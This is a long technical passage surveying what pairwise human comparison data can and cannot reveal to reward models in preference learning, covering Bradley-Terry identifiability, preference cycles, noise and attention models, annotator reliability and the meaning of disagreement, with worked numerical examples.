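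People normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt include their own unknown added constant. This doesn't matter when a language model only has to choose between answers to one prompt. But we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that, rather than learning a separate score for every possible answer. This lets it score new answers, but comparisons provide no information about a feature that never differs within a pair. If both answers in every pair are in English, for example, the model can't learn from them how much people care about the language of the answer.

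In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure connectivity, which is how well a set of comparisons covers the differences that matter in later use. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on general questions from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's judgements as the standard. Models trained on two safety datasets matched the standard on 74% and 75% of pairs. A model trained on a third dataset, which had between 5 and 18 times the connectivity of the safety datasets, matched it on 78%. UltraFeedback itself had less connectivity than the third dataset, but the model trained on it matched the standard on 82% of pairs. Pukdee and colleagues point out that this model also learned larger differences between scores.

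The size of a score difference depends on the assumed noise distribution. When 73% of people prefer a to b, the Bradley-Terry model gives a difference of 1, but a model with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 gives 0.62. It is hard to tell from the data which model is right, because their predictions are similar. If 73% also prefer b to c, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% prefer a to c, and the normal model predicts 89%.

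*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows how much an observer can learn without knowing the shape of the noise, as long as that shape is the same for every pair. In the example, a beats b as often as b beats c, so the two gaps are equal and the gap between a and c is twice as large as either. Given a rich enough set of answers, this reasoning determines all the scores up to a constant for each prompt and one overall multiplier. The multiplier doesn't matter if the developers fix in advance how far the language model may move from its earlier behaviour. It does matter if they set a penalty for moving instead, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

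### When no score fits

Every set of scores satisfies a simple condition. Going round a loop from a to b to c and back to a, the differences in scores must cancel:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each difference in scores equals a log-odds, so the log-odds must also sum to zero around every loop of compared answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse for connected comparisons: if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores produces them. One can construct these scores by giving one answer a score of 0 and adding up log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to each other answer. Two chains to the same answer form a loop, and since the log-odds around it sum to zero, both chains give the same score.

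For ten answers, this condition imposes 36 separate equations on the 45 pairwise probabilities, because ten scores have only nine independent differences. The probabilities can violate these equations even when people's preferences form an obvious ranking. If 73% prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c and 73% prefer a to c, the log-odds around the loop sum to about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The majority ranks a first, b second and c third, but no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three percentages.

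*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which people prefer the first of three answers to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1 in every comparison, so the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Three equally large groups with different orderings could produce the same rates.

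Training still produces an answer. The three answers are in the same position, so the best-fitting scores are equal and predict 50% for every pair. We can measure how badly they fit by the excess loss, which is how much the average loss exceeds what one would get by predicting the true probabilities. For a pair with true probability p and predicted probability q, the excess loss is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

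This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With p = 2/3 and q = 1/2, it is 0.057, and no choice of scores gives a lower average.

### What training learns instead

Pukdee and colleagues start with a table of the probability that people prefer each answer in every compared pair, for each prompt. Unlimited comparisons determine this table, whether or not any scores fit it. They prove that training chooses the scores whose predictions are closest to the table in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This is a projection of the table onto the set of tables that scores can produce.

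A single-score reward model can reverse a preference that is clear in the comparisons. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A beats both B and C, but if the data contain each pair equally often, training gives B the highest score.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 47% |
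| A and C | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 88% | 75% |

When all pairs appear equally often, training ranks answers by their average win rate, as the Borda count does in voting. B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, because B beats C so often. If people compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would rank first, although nobody's preferences had changed. The mix of pairs affects how quickly training finds scores, but it affects which scores training finds only when no scores fit the table exactly.

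More data do not correct the prediction errors that arise when scores cannot fit the table. Pukdee and colleagues constructed two simulated tables with the same projection, only one of which scores could fit, and trained reward models on up to 131,072 comparisons. In both cases the learned scores approached the projection. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where scores could fit the table, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points where they could not.

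Pukdee and colleagues also describe when scores fit the data. A table of comparisons fits the Bradley-Terry model if and only if it could have come from drawing the preferred and rejected answers independently, each from its own distribution. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times as common it is among preferred answers as among rejected ones. They warn that the model may not hold if, for instance, developers make each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related.

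Xing tested how badly real comparisons violate the loop condition, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The test treated each language model as an option with one score. After Xing left out ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models remained. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no scores could account for it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but it is small. Allowing for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the loss is 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much.

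Scores therefore describe the average popularity of these language models well. They may not describe individual answers as well, because the votes combine many prompts and voters, and combining them can create or hide cycles. In Xing's theory, cycles arise because people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others, but the votes can't establish that this is the cause.

### Information lost and cycles exposed

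The representation also limits how well scores can fit, because a reward model must give the same score to answers that its representation does not distinguish. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss is the sum of two parts. The first, the embedding loss, is the information lost when the representation merges different answers. They calculate it by replacing each probability in the table with the average over all pairs that the representation does not distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, is the further loss that arises because no scores can fit the averaged table.

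In the example, two yes-or-no features describe the three answers in the cycle: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A representation with only the first feature merges the first and third answers. One of these beats the second answer two-thirds of the time and the other beats it one-third of the time. They average 50%, so the cycle disappears from the averaged table and all of the 0.057 excess loss is embedding loss. A representation with both features distinguishes all three answers, so the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle reappears and the agreement cost is 0.057.

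When a representation becomes richer, keeping all its old distinctions and adding new ones, the embedding loss never rises. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost, and this bound never falls. They tested this on joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench), using two pretrained models to turn the texts into representations. On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they caution against assuming that richer representations are better.

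Cycles alone can't explain that last result. A reward model with a richer representation can reproduce its old scores by ignoring the new distinctions, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. In the example with three answers, it stays at 0.057. If the total rises, the scores are not the best available, perhaps because training stopped too early. In some of the tests, Dong and colleagues derived the scores from a fixed language model instead of fitting them. The decomposition is still useful to developers because it implies that a better representation will not bring the excess loss to zero if people's combined preferences contain cycles.

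This trade-off concerns fit, which is separate from identification. In the cycle, unlimited data would determine the best-fitting scores up to a constant, but those scores fit badly and misrepresent all three groups. Scores can also fit perfectly without revealing what people value, because equal scores fit an evenly divided population as well as an indifferent one.

### Comparing decisions instead of rewards

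Another objection to the standard model is that people may not judge behaviour by adding up its rewards. In robotics and games, researchers often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, and assume that the log-odds of preferring one clip to the other equal the difference in their total rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

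Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips both start with the vehicle five steps away. In the first it moves two steps closer, and in the second it moves two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people have no preference. But the first clip leaves the vehicle three steps from its goal, and the second leaves it seven steps away. The best possible total from the start was −5. After the first clip, the vehicle can still achieve that total, so the clip's regret is 0. After the second, it can achieve −9 at best, so that clip's regret is 4.

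Knox and colleagues prove that if people prefer clips with lower regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips determine which policies are optimal. Regret is never below zero, and a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. The clips that people never rank below any other therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces all the comparisons must have the same top clips and so the same optimal policies. The proof does not depend on the shape of the noise, and it holds even if people make no mistakes and the observer does not know how much they discount the future.

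Comparisons based on total reward can fail to determine the optimal policies in three cases:

- People make no mistakes and outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9, but in both cases people prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss.
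- A task can end at different times. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1. A vehicle with this reward would avoid its goal in order to keep earning points. The unknown constant, which is harmless when choosing between answers to one prompt, is harmful here.
- Each clip shows a single step. The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor, which often affects the best policy.

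However, in the proof for regret, two reward functions are equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in the original environment. For example, the employee discussed earlier may gain 10 points by staying late and lose 10 whenever she is tired, or she may gain only 1 point by staying late and not mind being tired. Under both reward functions, going home has a regret of 1 and staying late has none. Comparisons based on regret therefore cannot distinguish these reward functions, even though the functions give different predictions once staying late no longer makes her tired. Comparisons based on total reward could distinguish them, because a late day when tired is worth 10 points less than a late day when rested under the first function and the same under the second.

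Which model is right depends on how people compare clips. Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van earns or loses money, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69), but it left most of the variation unexplained. When Knox and colleagues trained reward functions on about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With several hundred, both models did well. The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which is less likely in tasks they do not understand.

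If people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by total reward, the developers learn an approximation of the advantage function instead of a reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The advantage function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. Mistaking it for a reward is often harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a system that maximises its total advantage still acts optimally. But estimation errors can make a loop of actions seem to have a positive total advantage, and the system may then repeat that loop forever.

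The same ambiguity affects language models. When people only compare answers to the same prompt, any set of scores could be either immediate rewards or advantages, since both readings predict the same choices. The difference matters in a conversation, where a clarifying question may be useless in itself but lead to a much better answer later. If the scores are rewards, a chatbot that picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn ignores that later benefit, but if they are advantages, people have already taken it into account. Knox and colleagues argue that treating the scores as advantages makes better sense of how developers use them, since developers generally train chatbots as if each reply were a separate task.

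### Fitting the whole table

Another option is to drop the single score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each answer several numbers. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ.

If v is 1 for every answer, this reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If v varies between answers, the general model can represent cycles. Placing the three answers from Dong and colleagues' example at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.89 gives log-odds of log 2 for each pair in the cycle, so the general model fits all three probabilities exactly.

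With enough numbers per answer, the model can fit any table of pairwise probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The model needs only one evaluation per answer, whereas earlier models that could represent cycles had to evaluate every pair.

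This flexibility makes it harder to predict comparisons that nobody has made. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities for nine pairs that connect ten answers determine the probabilities for all 45. The version with two numbers per answer has 17 free parameters for ten answers. The unrestricted model has 45, one for each pair, so the observed pairs don't help predict the others. The two numbers for a single answer also have no meaning by themselves, because rotating all the points around the circle by the same angle changes every u and v but leaves every predicted probability the same.

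A general preference model does not provide a ranking either. In the cycle, each answer loses to one of the others two-thirds of the time, so a developer who wants the best answer needs another rule. One common rule treats the choice as a game in which two players each try to give the answer people prefer. The solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time, which wins half the time against any of them. This avoids an arbitrary ranking, but it does not show which answer serves people best.

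Some models add a separate component for cycles to the score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) combines a Bradley-Terry score with a general preference model and requires the numbers in the second component to average to zero. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also separates differences in score from cycles. In the example where A beats both B and C, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. With equal weight on each pair, such a separation gives scores of 1.07 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, plus a cycle that adds 0.67 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Together the two components reproduce the three log-odds exactly, but the scores still rank B above A. The scores would change if the pairs had different weights.

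## What is lost when a reward model also learns noise or attention?

Developers can also keep one score per answer and loosen the assumption about noise instead. The Bradley-Terry model treats every comparison as equally noisy, so it can fit an even split only by giving both answers the same score. But people may split evenly because opinions of one answer vary widely, or because few of them notice what is wrong with it. A more flexible model can learn how much each answer's value varies, or how much attention each comparison gets. Developers then have to infer both the scores and these new quantities from the same percentages of people choosing each answer.

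### A mean and a spread for every answer

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a normal distribution of values, with a mean r and a standard deviation s. Someone who compares a with b draws a value from each distribution and picks the higher one. The probability of choosing a is then

P(a over b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

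Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two changes to this model never affect a comparison. Adding the same number to every mean doesn't change the differences between means, and multiplying all the means and deviations by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio in the formula.

Neither change affects the ranking of the means. The comparisons determine this ranking directly, because one answer has a higher mean than another exactly when more than half of people prefer it. A more cautious ranking, such as by the mean minus one standard deviation, also stays the same under both changes. As with single scores, the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice between answers to one prompt, but it does affect comparisons between prompts. Each prompt can now have its own multiplier as well as its own shift, so a standard deviation of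 2 on one prompt need not mean more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another.

A more harmful ambiguity arises when each prompt has few answers. Suppose a prompt has two answers, a and b, and 60% of people prefer a. This fits a mean for a that is 0.25 higher than b's, with a standard deviation of 1 for a and 0.1 for b. It fits equally well with the deviations swapped. A developer who ranks answers by the mean minus one standard deviation would choose b in the first case and a in the second.

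More answers per prompt can help. Comparing n answers in pairs gives n(n − 1)/2 percentages, and 2n − 2 unknowns remain after fixing the shift and the multiplier, so a prompt needs at least four answers to have at least as many percentages as unknowns. Even then, if every pair splits evenly, all the means are equal and the deviations could be anything. A neural network also applies what it learns from one prompt to others, which may narrow the possibilities, but the result then depends on which answers the network treats as alike.

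### Two thresholds identify both

Fang and colleagues' solution is to collect labels for single answers as well as comparisons. The labels record whether an answer's value reaches a low threshold, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂, much like rating it bad, normal or good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers for which Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂) equal the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds. Then r − τ₁ = s × z₁ and r − τ₂ = s × z₂, which gives

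s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. Answer a reaches the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, so z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0, and its mean and deviation are both 1. Answer b reaches the low threshold 98% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, so z₁ is about 2, its mean is 1 and its deviation is 0.5. People comparing a and b would split evenly, which would not show that opinions of a vary twice as much as opinions of b.

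The values 0 and 1 only set the units, but the thresholds must mean the same thing for every prompt. The labels are then enough to identify the means and deviations, and the comparisons only make the estimates more precise. The labels alone cannot show whether values follow a normal distribution, because some normal distribution fits any two probabilities as long as the second is lower. A third threshold could test this, and so could checking whether the labels predict the comparisons.

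Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. The table below shows accuracy on the RewardBench test for their smallest models, which have one billion parameters.

| Training data | Single score | Gaussian, no labels | Gaussian, labels from Skywork | Gaussian, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
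| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

The more flexible model did worse than the single-score model on three of the four datasets without labels, but better on all four with them. The gain was large only on MultiPref, where the single-score model did worse than guessing. On a second test, PPE-P, Skywork's labels added between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points over the single score. The gain can disappear in larger models. With eight billion parameters and HelpSteer2 data, the Gaussian model scored 88.2% on RewardBench without labels and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them.

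### What are labels from another model worth?

The threshold labels in these experiments came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from DeepSeek's language models acting as judges, not from people. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 86.1%, both far higher than the small models trained on their labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a better judge. None of the competing models received the labels, so the results can't separate this effect from the benefit of identifying the deviations. Training a single-score model on the same labels would have helped separate them.

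The labels also don't match the proof's assumption that labels and comparisons come from the same distribution of values. Fang and colleagues had a model score each answer, then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each answer gets one pair of labels from that model, so the labels don't show how much people disagree about the answer. The network can learn a spread from the labels only if it treats answers with different labels as similar. In PersonalLLM, even the comparisons contain no human disagreement, because the "votes" come from ten reward models.

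The method did recover both the means and the deviations in a simulation where the labels came from the right distribution. It still did better than the unlabelled Gaussian model when 40% of the labels were wrong. To get such labels for real answers, developers would need to ask many people whether answers are good enough.

### When people miss the difference

A wide spread of opinion is only one reason why a comparison may be close. Xing proposes a model in which the log-odds of preferring a to b are

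default + attention × (R(a) − R(b)).

R is the deliberative reward, the value that people would give an answer after taking in everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that can differ for every pair. The default covers whatever else affects the choice, such as the order of the answers or their format. People in this model see both answers but may miss what makes one better, whereas in the models of limited attention discussed earlier they overlook whole options.

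The formula is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people choose how much costly information to gather. In the standard version, a person's log-odds of choosing one option over another, given the facts, equal a prior tendency plus the difference in payoffs divided by the cost of information, so people pay less attention when information is costlier. Xing uses the formula as a simplified model of comparisons and does not fully derive it from the theory.

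Suppose an accurate answer is 3 points better than a fluent one containing a false claim that takes ten minutes to check. If attention is 0.1 and the default is zero, the log-odds are 0.3 and only 57% of people choose the accurate answer. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate the difference between the answers at just 0.3 points. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". The distinction matters for safety because the most serious faults in an answer may be the hardest to notice.

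### Any reward fits if defaults are free

We can learn nothing about the reward from comparisons alone if the default can be different for every pair. For any table of observed log-odds, any reward function and any levels of attention, we can set each pair's default to the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward difference. Adding attention times the reward difference to this default then gives back the observed log-odds.

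For example, if 73% of people prefer a to b, the log-odds are about 1. With attention at 0.5, this is consistent with a being 3 points better than b, with a default of −0.5, or 3 points worse, with a default of 2.5. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, one part of the explanation can compensate for any error in the other.

If all defaults are zero, the majority in each pair does reveal the better answer, because attention can't be negative. A reward function fits the data if and only if it agrees with every majority. How far apart it scores the two answers doesn't matter, because attention can make up for the size of the gap. Pairs where choices split evenly impose no restriction, since attention to them could be zero.

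This version of the model is testable. If most people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no reward function can match all three majorities. With ten answers and no ties, there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of majorities but only about 3.6 million rankings, so the model allows only about 1 in 10 million of the patterns. If the model is true and no pair is tied, comparing every pair identifies the whole ranking but not how much better one answer is than another.

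### Right majorities, wrong scores

The rigid model can do worse than this even when every majority is right. In the previous section's example, A wins both its comparisons but B gets the highest score. Xing attributes the percentages there to uneven attention, with deliberative rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and all defaults at zero.

| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds | People who choose the better answer |
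|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

People easily see that B is better than C, but mostly miss that A is better than C by twice as much. Suppose the observed log-odds are 2 for B over C, but only 0.4 for A over B and 0.4 for A over C. Let the fitted scores be x for A, y for B and 0 for C. If each pair appears equally often and the log-odds are small, training makes the fitted differences for each answer add up to the same total as its observed log-odds. This gives x + (x − y) = 0.4 + 0.4 for A and y + (y − x) = 2 − 0.4 for B, so x = 1.07 and y = 1.33. Without the small-log-odds approximation, the scores are 0.98 and 1.11, so B still ranks above A even though A is better.

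An observer who allows attention to vary but assumes zero defaults would infer the correct ranking from the majority choices, but could not tell rewards of 2, 1 and 0 from rewards of 100, 1 and 0. In this case, the flexible model cannot recover the sizes of the differences between rewards, while the Bradley-Terry model gets both the sizes and the ranking wrong.

A reward model can fit the choices perfectly and still make such errors. Suppose everyone pays the same attention, but each answer also gets a bonus for a familiar format, so that the default for a pair is the difference between the two bonuses. The log-odds then sum to zero around every loop, so the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. Each answer's score is its reward multiplied by attention, plus its bonus. If attention is 1, an answer whose reward is 1 point lower than its rival's but whose bonus is 2 points higher will score 1 point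 higher.

Low attention also makes data much less informative, even when the observer knows exactly how low it is and there are no defaults. Suppose one of two answers is better by 1 point, and the observer wants to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever answer it is. By Xing's lower bound, the observer needs at least 4 choices if attention is 1, at least 325 if it is 0.1, and more than 32,000 if it is 0.01, while no number of choices is enough if it is 0.

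### Do real votes show uneven attention?

In the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, the cyclic share of 4.2% was higher than sampling noise would explain. Xing counted only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, but the excess remained when the minimum was 50 votes (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Ties made up 31% of all votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides weakened the excess (p = 0.06), and it was no longer significant when Xing also included rarely compared pairs.

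If uneven attention causes the cycles, they should be larger where answers are harder to judge. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, compared with 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% for creative prompts, compared with 2.9%. For mathematical prompts it was no higher than expected from noise, although errors in mathematics can also be hard to spot. Even the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The votes are therefore only weak evidence that uneven attention causes the cycles, though they are still evidence against a single score for each model.

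### Response times, gaze and closer looks

An observer cannot separate attention from reward using choices alone. Xing reanalysed a 2017 experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which 25 people, in 31,854 trials, saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap in quality between the bars, from 0 to 3 steps, so the true difference was known. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

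People differed greatly in how well they saw the same gap. The log-odds of choosing the better bar rose by 0.45 per step for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a gap of one step, they would be right about 61% and 94% of the time, respectively. An observer who assumed equal attention would conclude that the gap was six times as large for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive.

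A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, ignoring which bar was better. Response time carried more information about the size of the gap, 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time is still a weak signal, since specifying one of four gap sizes can take up to 2 bits.

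People tended to choose the bar they looked at longer, much as they would tend to choose a default. For a given gap in quality, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in quality. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to judging chatbot answers. Slow choices between tilted bars suggest that the difference between the bars is small. But someone who misses a false claim in a fluent answer may choose quickly, as if the difference between the answers were obvious. Response time can distinguish differences people miss from small differences only if the observer knows how each kind affects it.

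Experiments could measure the default more directly by showing each pair in both orders, if the default depends only on which answer appears first. Suppose people choose a 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, so the log-odds are 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is attention times the reward difference, and half their difference, also 1, is the default for coming first. Showing both orders does not remove defaults that depend on the answers themselves, such as a preference for familiar formats.

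Another experiment is to have people look at the same pair more closely. If this raises attention and leaves the default alone, their choices move towards the better answer. For example, if 60% choose a after a quick look but only 27% do after checking the facts, then b is better, whatever the default is. But the default may change too, because in the theory of rational inattention it depends on how hard information is to acquire. Xing recommends experiments of this kind that vary time, access to information and help from AI.

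### Letting reliability vary

Many methods leave out defaults and let only a multiplier on the reward difference vary. This multiplier is the β of the Boltzmann-rational model, also called reliability or trust. How much the observer can still learn depends on which factors β is allowed to vary with.

| What β may depend on | What unlimited, well-connected comparisons reveal about rewards |
|---|---|
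| Nothing, and β is known | All differences between answers to the same prompt |
| The annotator, with negative values allowed | All those differences, up to one multiplier, which may be negative |
| The prompt | Those differences, up to a separate positive multiplier for each prompt |
| The pair of answers | Only which answer in each pair is better, and nothing if the pair splits evenly |

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, let β vary between crowdworkers. An ideal worker has a β of 1, one who clicks at random has a β of 0, and one who systematically picks the worse item has a β of −1. Only the product of β and the reward difference affects the choices, so they fix the average of the rewards at zero and their typical size at one.

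Fixing the average and size of the rewards still leaves their sign undetermined. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β predicts the same choices but swaps the reliable annotators with the adversarial ones. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough and the scale is fixed, the only remaining ambiguities are this reversal and a constant added to the rewards. They settle the sign by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where this was true, their method found the right sign about 99% of the time. But someone whose tastes are the opposite of the majority's also gets a negative β, and the method then treats each of their choices as evidence for the option they rejected.

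In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) write β as a known baseline term plus a weighted sum of the annotator's characteristics, such as age and familiarity with language models. The baseline identifies the rewards, because doubling every β and halving every reward, or reversing all the signs, would change a term assumed to be known. They applied this model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, using the first characteristic in each annotator's profile as the baseline. People aged 55 to 64 had a β 0.28 higher than the reference group's, and those unsure whether they had used a language model had a β 0.08 lower. Liu and colleagues interpret these differences in β as differences in rationality, but a group whose tastes differ from the shared reward would also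 have a low β.

These methods give each annotator a single β for all questions, although a person may be an expert on one subject and guess on another. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and co-authors that lets each annotator's expertise depend on the situation. It assumes expertise is never negative, which settles the sign, and uses trusted data to choose between trained versions of the model.

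In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set β separately for each comparison. They ask a language model how likely the person's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β when this seems likely. One example is the Linda problem, in which most people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

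Suppose three people give the biased answer to such a question and one gives the correct answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the biased answer scores 1.1 points higher. If β is 0.05 for the three biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct answer scores about 2.5 points higher. Because this β depends on which answer a person chose, it does not describe how noisily people choose, and the predicted probabilities of the two answers no longer add up to 100%. In effect, the method gives more weight to choices that the judge approves of.

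Horter and colleagues tested a varying β on questions with known answers, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% when β varied and 42.4% before this training. The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. The gain over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

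The judge's verdicts, rather than the comparisons, therefore identify which choices are mistakes. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to set how strongly β responds to the verdicts, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to be wrong. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. Probability theory can confirm that the judge is right in the Linda problem, but there may be no such check on whether people are mistaken when they prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one.

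## Can comparison data show what disagreement between people means?

When people split evenly between two chatbot answers, they may all be unsure and choosing almost at random. They may also form two camps that firmly disagree, one wanting bluntness and the other tact. Or they may have no preference and have chosen only because the form required an answer. A developer might average out the choices in the first case, train a separate model for each camp in the second, and ask for more information in the third.

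Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what forced choices reveal about these explanations. In their model, a person who compares two answers has some probability of preferring the first, some probability of preferring the second, and otherwise has no preference. The person's lean is the first probability minus the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. Three quantities describe the population:

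- The average direction, μ, is the mean of people's leans.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans between people.
- Non-preference, α, is how often people have no preference, on average.

When people without a preference are forced to choose, they pick each answer with equal probability. The first answer's share of the choices is then (1 + μ)/2, so we can learn only μ about the three quantities from anonymous forced choices.

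### What a 70% majority can mean

If 70% of choices go to the first answer, μ is 0.4. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the other two quantities, α and τ, can take any non-negative values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Here, α can be anything up to 0.6, and τ anything up to 0.84 − α. The table shows the populations at the four corners of this region.

| Population | Persistent disagreement (τ) | Non-preference (α) | How often people contradict themselves if asked twice |
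|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| 70% always prefer the first answer and 30% always prefer the second | 0.84 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% always prefer the first answer and 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Everyone prefers the first answer 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% |

The limit on α holds because the absolute value of a person's lean can't exceed the probability that they have a preference at all. Averaging over people gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Each lean is between −1 and 1, so its square is no larger than its absolute value, and the average squared lean is also at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² shows that the variance is at most 1 − α − μ².

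Asking the same people twice identifies persistent disagreement. A choice of the first answer counts as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, so a person's lean is their average choice. If a person's two choices are independent, the average product of those choices is the square of that person's lean. Averaging this over people and subtracting μ², the square of the population's average lean, gives τ, the covariance between the two choices. When 40% always prefer the first answer and the rest never have a preference, the average product is 0.4, so τ is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24. Two different people disagree 42% of the time in all four populations, and τ is also twice the difference between that rate and the rate at which people disagree with themselves.

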